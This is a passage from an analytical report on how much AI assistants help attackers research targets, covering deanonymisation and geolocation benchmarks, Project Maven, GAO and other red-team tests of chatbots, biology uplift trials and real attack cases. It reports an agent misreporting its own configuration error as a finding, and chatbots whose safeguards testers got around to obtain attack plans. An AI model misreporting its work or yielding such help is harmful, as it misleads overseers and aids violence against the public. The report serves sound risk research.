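Sceptics can draw the strong conclusion from these cases that lack of target information held nobody back. In every case the attackers found a target they wanted, and none of the accounts mentions an AI assistant, although attackers in some later plots consulted chatbots. Mueller and Stewart also found that Islamist plotters in the United States scarcely needed the internet to select targets, which supports the same conclusion.

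Court records and inquiries mostly cover people who attacked or came close. Suppose 100 people each want to attack a target they know too little about, and 80 settle for somewhere familiar while 20 give up. The records will show 80 attackers who knew their targets well, much as they would if the other 20 had never existed. They will contain no sign that a lack of information had held anyone back.

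The effort attackers put into gathering information is better evidence of whether they lacked it. Hamas assigned a large staff to collecting information, Lashkar-e-Taiba sent a man abroad five times, Earl commissioned filming and Boelter spent months on his preparations. They would not have gone to such trouble for information they already had. The claim that nobody lacked information is therefore wrong if it means that attackers had all the information they wanted, but much more plausible if it means that they could nearly always find something to attack.

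The groups mostly sought extra information about how a place looked or worked at the time, or where a person would be. This fits RAND's distinction between choosing a target and planning an attack. Groups can get some of this information only by visiting the place. Hamas's use of soldiers' online posts is the main exception, because public material showed it the inside of places its members could not visit.

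Large organisations could make up for missing information with staff, money and time, and had little trouble choosing targets without AI. The men who burned the warehouse were given the target as part of the job. An AI assistant could have helped Wagner find more warehouses, but Wagner was already short of people to carry out the attacks.

Most lone attackers avoid the problem by choosing somewhere familiar or obvious. A lack of target information is most likely to have held back the few who want to find particular, less prominent people and lack Boelter's patience, and small groups that can carry out a difficult attack but have nobody to research it. Neither kind appears among these four cases, and the records can't show how many there are. Their chance of choosing a target well without AI could be closer to 30 percent than 90, even if it is close to 90 for most people who attack.

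## How accurately AI systems identify people, places and sites

An AI assistant can substitute for a human researcher only if its answers are right often enough to use. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of all cases that it gets right. A system that is shown 100 strangers, names one correctly and gives no answer for the rest has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 1 percent. Finding one particular person requires high recall, but low recall can be enough for someone who would settle for any member of a group, as long as precision is high.

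Researchers measure these skills on programmers, holiday photographs and lakes, not on targets, and mostly one skill at a time.

### People behind pseudonyms

The best-known figures come from the study that Lermen and colleagues published in February 2026. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to a page with their real names. An AI model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An agent then got the summary and searched the web for the person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86. (The published figures leave one profile unaccounted for.)

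The system correctly identified 226 of the 338 people, a recall of 67 percent. Of the 251 names it gave, 226 were correct, a precision of 90 percent. At $1 to $4 per profile, searching for all 338 people cost between $338 and $1,352, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. That doesn't include the cost of working out which 25 names were wrong.

These people were easier to find than most users of pseudonyms. Somebody who publishes a link to their real name has little reason to be careful about what else they write. The summaries also kept employers, universities, interests and the names of acquaintances, because none of these identifies a person alone, although together they often did (the mosaic effect). A person trying to hide would probably have mentioned fewer of these details.

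A smaller test came closer to real conditions. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists talked about their past research. It named a person in 11 cases and refused or abstained in the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, which gives a recall of 27 percent and a precision of 82 percent. These figures depend on the researchers' judgment because there was no answer key. Scientists are also unusually easy to match because they publish their work.

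People who have written more are much easier to identify. In another experiment, the researchers tried to match Reddit users' film reviews in one community with the same users' reviews in others. When the system was set so that nine in ten of its matches were correct, it matched 3 percent of users who had discussed only one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had discussed ten or more.

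Recall falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. In the study, increasing the number of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000 reduced recall only from 68 to 55 percent. The study estimates that recall would still be 27 percent with 100 million candidates, although this extrapolates far beyond the range tested.

A user can avoid most errors by accepting fewer matches. The researchers used 987 people's professional profiles to look for their Hacker News accounts. At 90 percent precision they found 54 percent of the accounts, or about 535 right answers and 59 wrong ones. At 99 percent precision they found 45 percent, or about 445 right answers and four or five wrong ones. An older statistical method that used no language model found 0.1 percent of the accounts at either precision level. The models tested included GPT-5.2, which is about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

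In all these matching experiments, however, the candidates included the right answer. Many real accounts belong to people who have left too little online for anyone to find them, and a system can only abstain or guess wrong about those. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be about the same for ordinary profiles as for their test profiles. In the first test that rate was 25 in 338, or 7.4 percent.

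Suppose somebody runs the agent on 1,000 accounts, of which only 100 belong to people it could find. It names 67 of those 100 correctly and about seven wrongly, and it gives about 67 wrong names for the other 900. Only 67 of the 141 names are right, so precision has fallen from 90 percent to less than 50 percent, although the agent is no worse than before. Each correct name now costs between $15 and $60. That is still cheap compared with a human investigator, but the user would have to work out which names are correct.

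### Photographs

Researchers have tested geolocation more than any of the other skills, and their results appear contradictory because they used different standards for a correct answer.

In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models from that year on 500 phone photographs they had taken in California to resemble the pictures people post of their own lives. Many were posed selfies or pictures of homes. An answer counted as correct if it fell within 564 metres of the true location, the distance at which California law treats a location as sensitive. The reasoning models averaged 12 percent with one guess per photograph and 15 percent with three. GPT-5 reached 22 percent with three guesses.

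This was about twice the accuracy of 268 people recruited online, who could search the web but had little geolocation experience. The comparison excludes Anthropic's Claude models, which rarely gave a usable address. The models did worse on pictures of homes than of people in public places, and worst on pictures whose only clues were in a reflection.

A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers almost exactly one square kilometre, which in a city can contain thousands of homes. About one in eight answers were right, and even those might therefore identify only the neighbourhood. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models make it much easier for people without expertise to work out where someone is. Their figures support this much better for finding a person's neighbourhood than for finding their exact address.

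Newer models do better on some photographs. *GeoContext* (September 2026) counts an answer as right if it is within one kilometre and names something more specific than a city. Claude Opus 5 managed this in 53 percent of trials, one of Google's Gemini Flash models in 51 percent and the older, smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 25 percent. The photographs were different from those in California, so the rise from 12 to 53 percent does not measure a year's progress. In some trials the user also gave a hint about the location, so the *GeoContext* percentages overstate the models' unaided skill.

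The experiment tested how models respond to hints. Claude Opus 5 gave the hint as its answer in 19 percent of trials, and the smallest open-weight model did so in 42 percent. Models also confirmed false claims about a photograph's location. WITNESS staff had noticed the same behaviour in an older Gemini model, and the experiment found it in much newer ones. An assistant is therefore least useful for checking a location when the user already has the wrong place in mind.

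Narrowing a photograph's location from the neighbourhood to the exact spot remains very hard for AI systems. *Where or Who?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol this autumn on 4,536 photographs from Flickr, and each placed only about 0.5 percent of them within ten metres. A specialised system called G3, which compares a photograph with a database of pictures whose locations it knows, placed 14 percent within ten metres. But its database contained 467 of the test photographs, so part of its success came from looking up the answer. *Where or Who?* found that this kind of overlap, including other pictures by the same photographers, was enough to change which systems ranked highest. Published accuracy figures for specialised systems, especially high ones, therefore warrant some suspicion.

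Whether AI models locate images more accurately than people depends on which people they are compared with. In *GeoAgent* (2026), from August, models could move around in street-level images before guessing the location. Half of Gemini 3.0 Flash's guesses were within five kilometres, and it named the right city 50 percent of the time. The human reference had a median error of 996 kilometres and named the right city 7 percent of the time. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), published in November, none of 23 models matched expert players on rounds taken from competitions. The experts scored 4,770 points out of 5,000, equivalent to missing every location by 70 kilometres. The strongest result shown for a model was 4,352 points, by Claude Opus 4.8, equivalent to missing by 207 kilometres. The experts' score used the better of two players' guesses in each round, which gave them an advantage.

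The two results are compatible, because AI systems are far better at geolocation than ordinary people and somewhat worse than the best people. Ordinary people are usually the right comparison for judging uplift, since few lone attackers are likely to be expert geolocators. However, neither test measured how well people do with a model's help, because the humans and models worked separately.

Medians also don't show how large the worst errors are. Half of Gemini's guesses in *GeoAgent* were within five kilometres, but its average error was more than 900 kilometres because some guesses were on the wrong continent. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, much of the difference between models came from whether they answered. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 lost points by abstaining, but when they answered, they scored higher on average than GPT-5.4, which always answered. They may have skipped the hardest rounds, so this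 doesn't prove that they were better at geolocation, but it does mean that a low score can result from abstaining rather than from bad guesses.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *Learning to Wander* (March 2026) found that the best of China's open Qwen models competed closely with the leading closed models, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was still ahead. In *GeoContext*, two newer Qwen models correctly identified about 31 and 33 percent of locations. The larger model has nearly thirty times as many parameters but scored only two percentage points higher, so a user without expensive computers would lose little accuracy.

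### Satellite images

The most demanding recent test of AI on satellite images covers land rather than buildings. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models, working as agents, the unprocessed satellite records of 56 sites, going back as far as 1984. The agents had to handle clouds and differences between satellites on their own, then answer 238 questions, such as whether a lake had shrunk or when a forest had burned. They got credit for a question only if they answered it correctly in all three attempts.

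The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly answered 85 percent of the questions that could be answered from the record, taking less than five minutes on each. This work normally needs a trained analyst. The six leading models correctly answered 92 percent of the questions they could settle by calculating from measurements in the record, but 61 percent of those that required them to work out from the images what was on the ground.

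GPT-6 Astra and two related models often failed by replying that there was too little evidence, mostly without opening a single image. When they did answer, they were right in 85 to 98 percent of runs. Gemini 3 Flash tended to answer even when it had too little evidence. It reported the problem in only five of the 36 runs where the evidence was too thin, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so 35 times. A user who could not check the images would find it hard to tell whether a model that declined to answer could have identified the subject, or whether a confident answer was correct.

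Somebody who repeated a question and trusted any answer that came back the same would miss many of Claude Opus 5.5's errors, because they were concentrated on the same questions. The model was right in 88.8 percent of single runs. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have been right three times in a row on only 70 percent of questions (0.888³). Instead, it was right all three times on 193 questions (85 percent), some of the time on 13 and never on 20.

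Zhang and colleagues then altered the data from one satellite, usually by raising or lowering its measurements from 2018 onwards by up to 20 percent. An agent could detect each alteration by comparing that satellite's data with data from the others. Even so, 54 percent of the previously correct answers became wrong in the way the altered data suggested. The reporters who counted damage at American bases avoided this kind of mistake by comparing Iranian images with European and American ones. The agents also had several sources, but half the time they did not check one against another.

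This evidence is indirect for target research because the satellites in the test show forests, lakes and towns, but very little of a single building. Tests with more varied images suggest that models are also weak on fine detail. *OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 models on 28 kinds of task using more than 9,000 overhead images, and found them limited in fine detail, reasoning and coping with degraded images. *VLRS-Bench* (2026) found general models worse at spatial planning than at judging what had already happened, and often worse than smaller models trained specially for overhead images. Both papers came out early in 2026 and tested models that are now several generations old, so the scores matter less than the kinds of weakness they found.

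Counting objects in a large scene is difficult for both people and AI models. In *XLSAR-Bench* (2026), a November test that used very large radar images, 20 human experts scored between 70 and 100 percent depending on the task, with their lowest scores on counting. On one counting task, two older open-weight models did no better than guessing. A model's low score on counting may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the model's limitations.

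### Combining sources

An analyst has to decide which facts matter and whether they fit together. Benchmarks measure this judgment poorly because it has no simple answer key. Most studies also use easier material than an analyst would face in practice. For example, Palmieri and colleagues report that a group of studies on automated collection used only English sources on the open web.

To test AI systems without an answer key, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded them on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as data analysis, graphic design and planning research, and marked the results by the standard they would apply to an employee. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on those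 that needed judgment.

While running an experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. The equivalent in open-source research would be concluding that a bakery has closed because its website does not load.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They did better at describing a single site, and two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor.

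An attacker could do without much of what Epoch AI requires of its staff, such as well-made charts. But a mistake about who lives at a location would defeat the purpose of the research.

### Project Maven in Somalia

The American military had analysts, drones and its own intelligence to check AI against, but its experience is not encouraging. Project Maven, which is a Pentagon programme and not an AI assistant, uses AI to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in images and video, and combines them with other data. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and the news site The Intercept, examined what happened after the programme reached Somalia in December 2017.

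Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays figures for the two years before Maven's arrival and the two years after. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes accompanied by reports of civilians killed or injured rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

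Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, while total deaths more than tripled. No one can attribute the rise in deaths per strike to AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Bot Mutiny quotes The Intercept's own judgment that establishing AI's role across enough cases is close to impossible. The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that AI visibly reduced harm to civilians, but only weak evidence that AI increased it. The software is also almost nine years older than today's models.

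A case from Syria shows more clearly where such a system can go wrong. In 2019, during the American raid on the leader of the Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human analysts had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. One of the men inside, whom Shabibi calls Barakat, said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

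If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, so a better detector would not have helped. The mistake was about who was in the vehicle and what they were doing, and a commander backed by a large intelligence organisation did not catch it in time.

### Errors in a long list

The systems are most reliable at gathering facts about well-documented people, calculating from clean data and recognising roughly where a picture was taken. They are much less reliable at finding the exact place, interpreting what an image shows and noticing that a source is false. A useful entry on a list usually needs several of these to go right. Suppose that the system has the right person 90 percent of the time, as in the Hacker News test. Suppose also that a supporting fact is correct 93 percent of the time, as with the most accurate of the models that Chen and colleagues used to compile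 profiles, and that the fact is still current 90 percent of the time, which is an invented figure. The chance that all three hold is

0.90 × 0.93 × 0.90 ≈ 0.75.

At 75 percent accuracy, about 25 entries in a list of 100 would be wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that a given ten entries are all right is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent.

Errors in a list compiled by an AI system hinder honest investigators more than they protect the public, because an attacker may need far fewer correct entries. If 75 of 100 entries are correct and each takes 15 minutes to check, a newspaper that publishes the list needs 25 hours to make sure every entry is right. An attacker may need only one entry, and can check it in 15 minutes or accept a 25 percent chance that it is wrong.

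The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but the evidence suggests they often are not. An agent that trusts one altered satellite image or a user's mistaken hint can get many entries wrong for the same reason. Some lists will therefore be almost entirely sound, while a large part of others will be worthless. Checking a few entries gives limited warning if the mistake affects a different part of the list.

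Wrong identifications can also endanger uninvolved people. If an agent gives the wrong name for a pseudonymous account, the name usually belongs to a real person with a similar job or history, whom an attacker might then target. The error rates in these tests limit how accurately attackers could choose their victims, but do not guarantee that there would be fewer victims.

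## What tests of chatbots and novices have measured

Most accuracy tests of AI systems use innocent tasks, such as working out where a holiday photograph was taken. Other tests check whether a chatbot will help someone who appears to be planning an attack. The best known is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced, in less than 12 hours, information that could help an attacker, including specific targets, locations and timing.

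### GAO's covert test

GAO ran the test in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, without telling the companies. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's summary of the full report, describes the design. GAO randomly assigned each chatbot one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid, and investigators tested it using ordinary subscriber accounts. Each test would end as soon as the chatbot supplied something that looked workable, or after 24 working hours if it never did. All four tests ended in less than 12 working hours.

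All four chatbots suggested a specific location in a major American city, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Two suggested an exact date and time, and one suggested only a season. Each chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request, but the investigators got around them. GAO has not published its prompts or disclosed which chatbot produced which plan, so nobody can use the results to rank the companies.

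To judge the plans, GAO consulted the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026) and a director at an association of electric companies. The investigators also did their own research and visited suggested locations. They called a plan "viable" if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions" (Lichtenberg, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, 2026). This definition does not require that the plan would succeed, and GAO did not test every step. GAO also found mistakes, including a map with roads in the wrong places.

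The experts mainly knew about explosives and the grid, so their verdict is better evidence about methods of attack than about the choice of target. No published account mentions a check of whether the chatbots' targets were better than those an investigator could have named unaided. A chatbot's suggestion of a large building in a big city probably was not. Most of the plotters Mueller and Stewart studied had no trouble thinking of somewhere to attack.

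### The missing comparison

GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new", but writes that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". No investigators attempted the same scenarios with a search engine, so the test measured only how long planning took with chatbots. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that the companies made the same objection.

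They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they are right that GAO's test lacked a comparison. GAO could have given a second team the same scenarios, a search engine and 12 hours, then asked the same experts to judge both sets of plans without knowing which was which. The second team might have produced nothing usable, done nearly as well, or matched the chatbots on locations but fallen far behind on methods. Without that comparison, neither side knows how much the chatbots added. GAO didn't need a comparison to establish that an outsider could defeat the safeguards, which is a serious finding.

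OpenAI and Google also pointed out that GAO had tested older versions. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that GAO had used a paid American account, which it treats as lower-risk and moderates differently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from its system, and said it uses several layers of protection because any single one can fail. All four companies said they had improved their products since the test, but GAO has not published a repeat that could confirm this.

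GAO also concluded that misuse of the technology "represents a growing risk to national and economic security" (quoted in Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). Four tests in one spring cannot show that a risk is growing, because that requires measurements from at least two different times.

### Four out of four, and three out of 325

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said the tests were not "a statistically significant sample". If a determined tester succeeded on only 47 percent of attempts, four successes in four attempts would still happen about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). GAO's result is therefore compatible with safeguards that hold anywhere from about half the time to almost never.

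OpenAI gave a figure that seems to contradict GAO's. It reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and found that three fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. That is a failure rate of 0.9 percent. But someone who keeps asking gets many chances. If every response had an independent 0.9 percent chance of being a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 325 responses would be

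1 − (1 − 3/325)³²⁵ ≈ 0.95.

If each attempt were independent, a chatbot that handled 99 percent of requests properly would still eventually mishandle one from nearly everyone who kept trying. In practice, attempts are not independent, because a user learns from each refusal and the company may close the account.

Counting bad responses can also miss the mosaic effect, in which benign answers together contribute to a harmful plan. One company, which FedScoop does not name, told GAO that about a third of its chatbot's answers to more than 300 prompts were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Someone who reviews the answers one at a time may find almost nothing wrong with a conversation that is dangerous as a whole.

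### Tests with more chatbots and more requests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots between 5 November and 11 December 2025. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) describes the method. The researchers invented two teenagers, one in the United States and one in Ireland. In 18 scenarios, the teenagers first showed signs of mental distress, then asked about the locations of possible targets and about weapons. The researchers used the free version of each chatbot with its default settings.

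Perplexity gave what the researchers called actionable assistance in 100 percent of tests, Meta AI in 97 percent and DeepSeek in 96 percent. ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Replika did so in most tests. Snapchat's My AI refused in 54 percent of tests and Claude in 68 percent. Claude also actively discouraged violence in 76 percent of tests, so it must sometimes have discouraged the teenager and answered anyway. Character.AI was the only chatbot that explicitly encouraged violence.

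These figures mainly measure whether a chatbot detects that a user may be dangerous. The address of a politician's office is an ordinary fact, and supplying it is wrong only because of what the user has just written. CCDH and CNN chose a sensible test for this purpose, but a high score for assistance need not mean much uplift. Perplexity, which did worst, is built around web search, and a user who gets an office address from it could have typed the same question into an ordinary search engine.

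OpenAI described the method as adversarial, and Meta said that simulated conversations do not reflect how real people behave. Meta's objection has some merit, because nobody knows how many people planning violence reveal their state of mind as clearly as the simulated users did. If most reveal less, their messages would contain fewer warning signs, and chatbots might refuse less often than they did in the test.

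Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog supported by the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate, published a larger test in July 2026. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that the researchers sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real cases of terrorist use. They judged 32 percent of the results "genuinely usable", and the share rose to 42 percent when they reworded the requests. These figures are shares of requests, although DW's introduction says that about a third of chatbots might help extremists. A one-third share could come from a third of the models answering every request or from every model answering a third of them.

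With 2,300 requests, chance would move the 32 percent figure by only about two points either way. The choice of requests matters much more. The models refused some subjects far more often than others, so a different mix of subjects would have produced a different average. The rise from 32 to 42 percent shows how much wording matters too. The figure is useful for comparing models given the same requests, but it does not estimate how often a real extremist gets help.

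### Why a compliance test cannot measure uplift

All three are compliance tests, although the researchers also judged whether the answers were viable, actionable or usable, as well as counting refusals. None compared people who had a chatbot with similar people who did not, so the tests did not measure what people could do without one.

Compliance still matters, because a chatbot that refuses gives no help. Let h be the share of would-be attackers who get help from a chatbot, and u the uplift among those who do. If people whom the chatbot refuses do as well as they would have done without it, then

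average uplift = h × u.

Compliance tests measure h, but the average uplift also depends on u, so h alone is not enough to estimate it. If u is 20 percentage points, the average uplift is 6.4 points when 32 percent of attackers get help, and 19 points when persistence raises that share to 95 percent. If u is one point, as it was for the retired teacher with her list of libraries, the average uplift cannot exceed one point, even if the chatbot never refuses.

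People who study extremists' use of AI have different guesses about u. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will find most information eventually, but told DW that AI changes "speed, ease and comprehensiveness". He worries more about AI's ability to hold a conversation, because having "a bomb-making coach" is quite different from finding a manual. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, expects more attacks that involve AI, but doubts that AI will make attacks more successful or much more numerous. Hadley and Dass could both be right if an assistant mainly saves time. An experiment could test whether it does more than that.

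### How the biology trials work

Biosecurity researchers have done the most to measure uplift directly. In a typical trial, they randomly assign volunteers to two groups that attempt the same tasks. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use an AI system. Graders who do not know which group each volunteer was in then score the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be younger, keener or better at research. With random assignment, the groups should be alike on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI system. GAO also used random assignment, but it assigned chatbots to scenarios and had no group without a chatbot.

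The 2024 trials are now mostly of historical interest because they used models far weaker than today's. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students. Access to the model raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), RAND had small teams plan fictional attacks and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a language model.

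Two trials published in February 2026 are more useful, and their results look contradictory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had 153 novices attempt tasks in a real laboratory that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

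That range includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit. So few people finished the sequence that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. With about 76 people per group and a baseline of 6.6 percent, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement only if AI more than triples the success rate, to about 22 percent. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, though it is good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in the summer of 2025.

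*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Scores for experts with only the internet were available for four sets of problems, and novices with AI beat them on three. But the models often did better alone than novices did with them, which means that many users failed to get the models' best answers or replaced good answers with worse ones.

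The contrast fits the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. A model can supply a correct answer to a written problem, which the user only has to recognise and copy. Laboratory work also requires steady hands and some sense of when a culture looks wrong. However, the two trials used different people, tasks and measures, so the contrast is suggestive, and subtracting one result from the other would not be valid.

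### From biology to target research

The computer trial looks more relevant to target research, which is mostly reading, but for several reasons its fourfold gain may not apply there.

Biology novices with only the internet did badly, so there was a lot of room for a chatbot to improve their results. There is much less room to help most attackers, because they choose familiar or obvious targets. A chatbot could help much more in the rarer case of an attacker who wants to find an obscure person or site and has no idea how to look.

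The biology problems also had answers that graders could check against a key. Choosing a target requires deciding what to look for, which is closer to the judgment that Epoch AI found models lacked when it gave them its own staff's work. A model that answers set questions well may still be of little use to someone who asks it the wrong questions.

Mistakes in a list of addresses are also often harder to notice than mistakes in a laboratory, where a failed step is often visible and the novice can try again. An out-of-date address looks the same as a correct one until somebody goes there, so novices might overestimate how good their AI-assisted lists are.

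### A trial on village halls

No published trial appears to have compared novices doing open-source research with and without an AI assistant. The closest studies, by Chen and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues, measured people and AI systems separately, so they don't show how much an AI assistant would help a novice.

Researchers could run such a trial without mentioning violence, because harmless questions require the same skills. They could ask participants to find ten village halls for a puppet theatre touring a rural region abroad. Each hall must have a stage, be open in March, seat at least 80 people and be a short walk from a bus stop. No single source lists the suitable halls, so participants would have to search parish newsletters, council minutes, timetables and photographs, much of this material in a language they do not read. They would then have to combine the facts, check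 that they are current and choose the halls. The task involves no private individuals or sensitive sites.

Before the trial, the researchers telephone every hall in the region to make an answer key. They then recruit adults with no research training and randomly assign them to work with or without an AI assistant. Everyone can search the web, has four hours, and earns a bonus for a good list. A participant succeeds if at least eight of the ten halls on their list meet every condition. The researchers publish this rule in advance so that they cannot later choose one that makes the results look better.

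The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. Suppose they expect 30 percent of people to succeed without AI and want to notice a rise to 50 percent. They use the conventional 5 percent significance level, so a useless assistant would have only a 5 percent chance of appearing to make a difference. They also want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

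n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.5 and p̄ is their average, 0.4. The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent level and 0.84 to 80 percent power. Then

n = [1.96 × √0.48 + 0.84 × √0.46]² / 0.2²
= [1.358 + 0.570]² / 0.04
≈ 93.

The trial therefore needs about 186 people who finish. If 15 percent drop out, the researchers should recruit about 110 per group. The same formula gives very different numbers for other effects:

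| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 15 |
| 30% | 50% | 93 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 |
| 90% | 95% | 435 |

A small trial is enough if AI greatly improves what novices can do, but detecting a modest benefit takes many more participants. A company that tested 20 people per group and found no significant difference would have learned very little. Even with 93 per group, the estimate would be rough. If 30 percent succeeded without AI and 50 percent with it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the uplift would run from about 6 to 34 percentage points.

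The group without AI would also provide a first measurement of how well people do this kind of research unaided. With 93 people and a success rate of 30 percent, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, easily small enough to distinguish 30 percent from 90. A measured figure for ordinary novices would be better than the invented ones people must use now, although volunteers looking for village halls are not attackers.

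Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so the researchers would have to decide whether to block those answers for the control group. A third group using a freely downloadable model would help a company judge what its own product adds, and would bring the total to about 279. The researchers should also run the assistant without a human user, to see whether novices improve or worsen its work.

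A second, easier task, such as choosing ten famous theatres in the capital under similar conditions, would test whether the benefit depends on how obscure the venues are. If the labour-cost argument is right, AI should help much more with village halls than with theatres. The researchers could also ask participants to mark the halls they would book without telephoning first. If people with AI produce better lists but also mark more unsuitable halls, the assistant has made them more productive but less careful.

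The assistant would have no reason to refuse such a harmless request. The trial would therefore measure u, the uplift among people who get help, and h would still have to come from compliance tests. Volunteers also have only an afternoon, while Boelter spent months preparing. The researchers should therefore score each list after one hour and after four, and let some participants return for several more days. If people without AI eventually catch up, the assistant only saves time. The time saved would matter most to attackers who are in a hurry or likely to give up.

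## What attackers and armed groups have done with AI

Evidence of what attackers ask AI assistants for comes from chat logs, police statements and interviews with former fighters. A trial with volunteers could not provide this evidence, though it could measure how much an assistant helps a novice.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts over 30 publicly known cases of people using AI for practical help with terrorism, other extremist violence or mass killings. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published a narrower count in October 2026. Its *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* identified at least 11 terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI.

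The 70 deaths are linked to AI, but AI did not necessarily cause them. The total includes the victims of an attacker who asked a chatbot about a weapon, even if that person would have carried out the same attack anyway.

### Seven attacks and plots

One of the fullest public records comes from the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and injured five. WKMG, a Florida television station, obtained thousands of conversations that the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, had with ChatGPT over a year, and reported on them in *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026). He discussed loneliness, religion, video games and earlier attacks. In the month of the shooting, he also asked about publicity, guns and timing.

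Ikner brought up the university himself, so ChatGPT did not choose the target. It answered his question about timing, but anyone who spent a few days on campus could have worked out the answer.

In the same month, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old inspired by the Islamic State on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. According to Broekaert and Clarke, investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. An Islamic State supporter would have little need for an assistant to think of either target. The logs gave the authorities evidence against him, and there is no sign that the answers brought him closer to an attack.

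GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists three more cases from 2025. In January a man died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May a 16-year-old carried out a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after using AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack. In June New York police arrested someone for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks. The suspect claimed to have used AI to help make the bomb.

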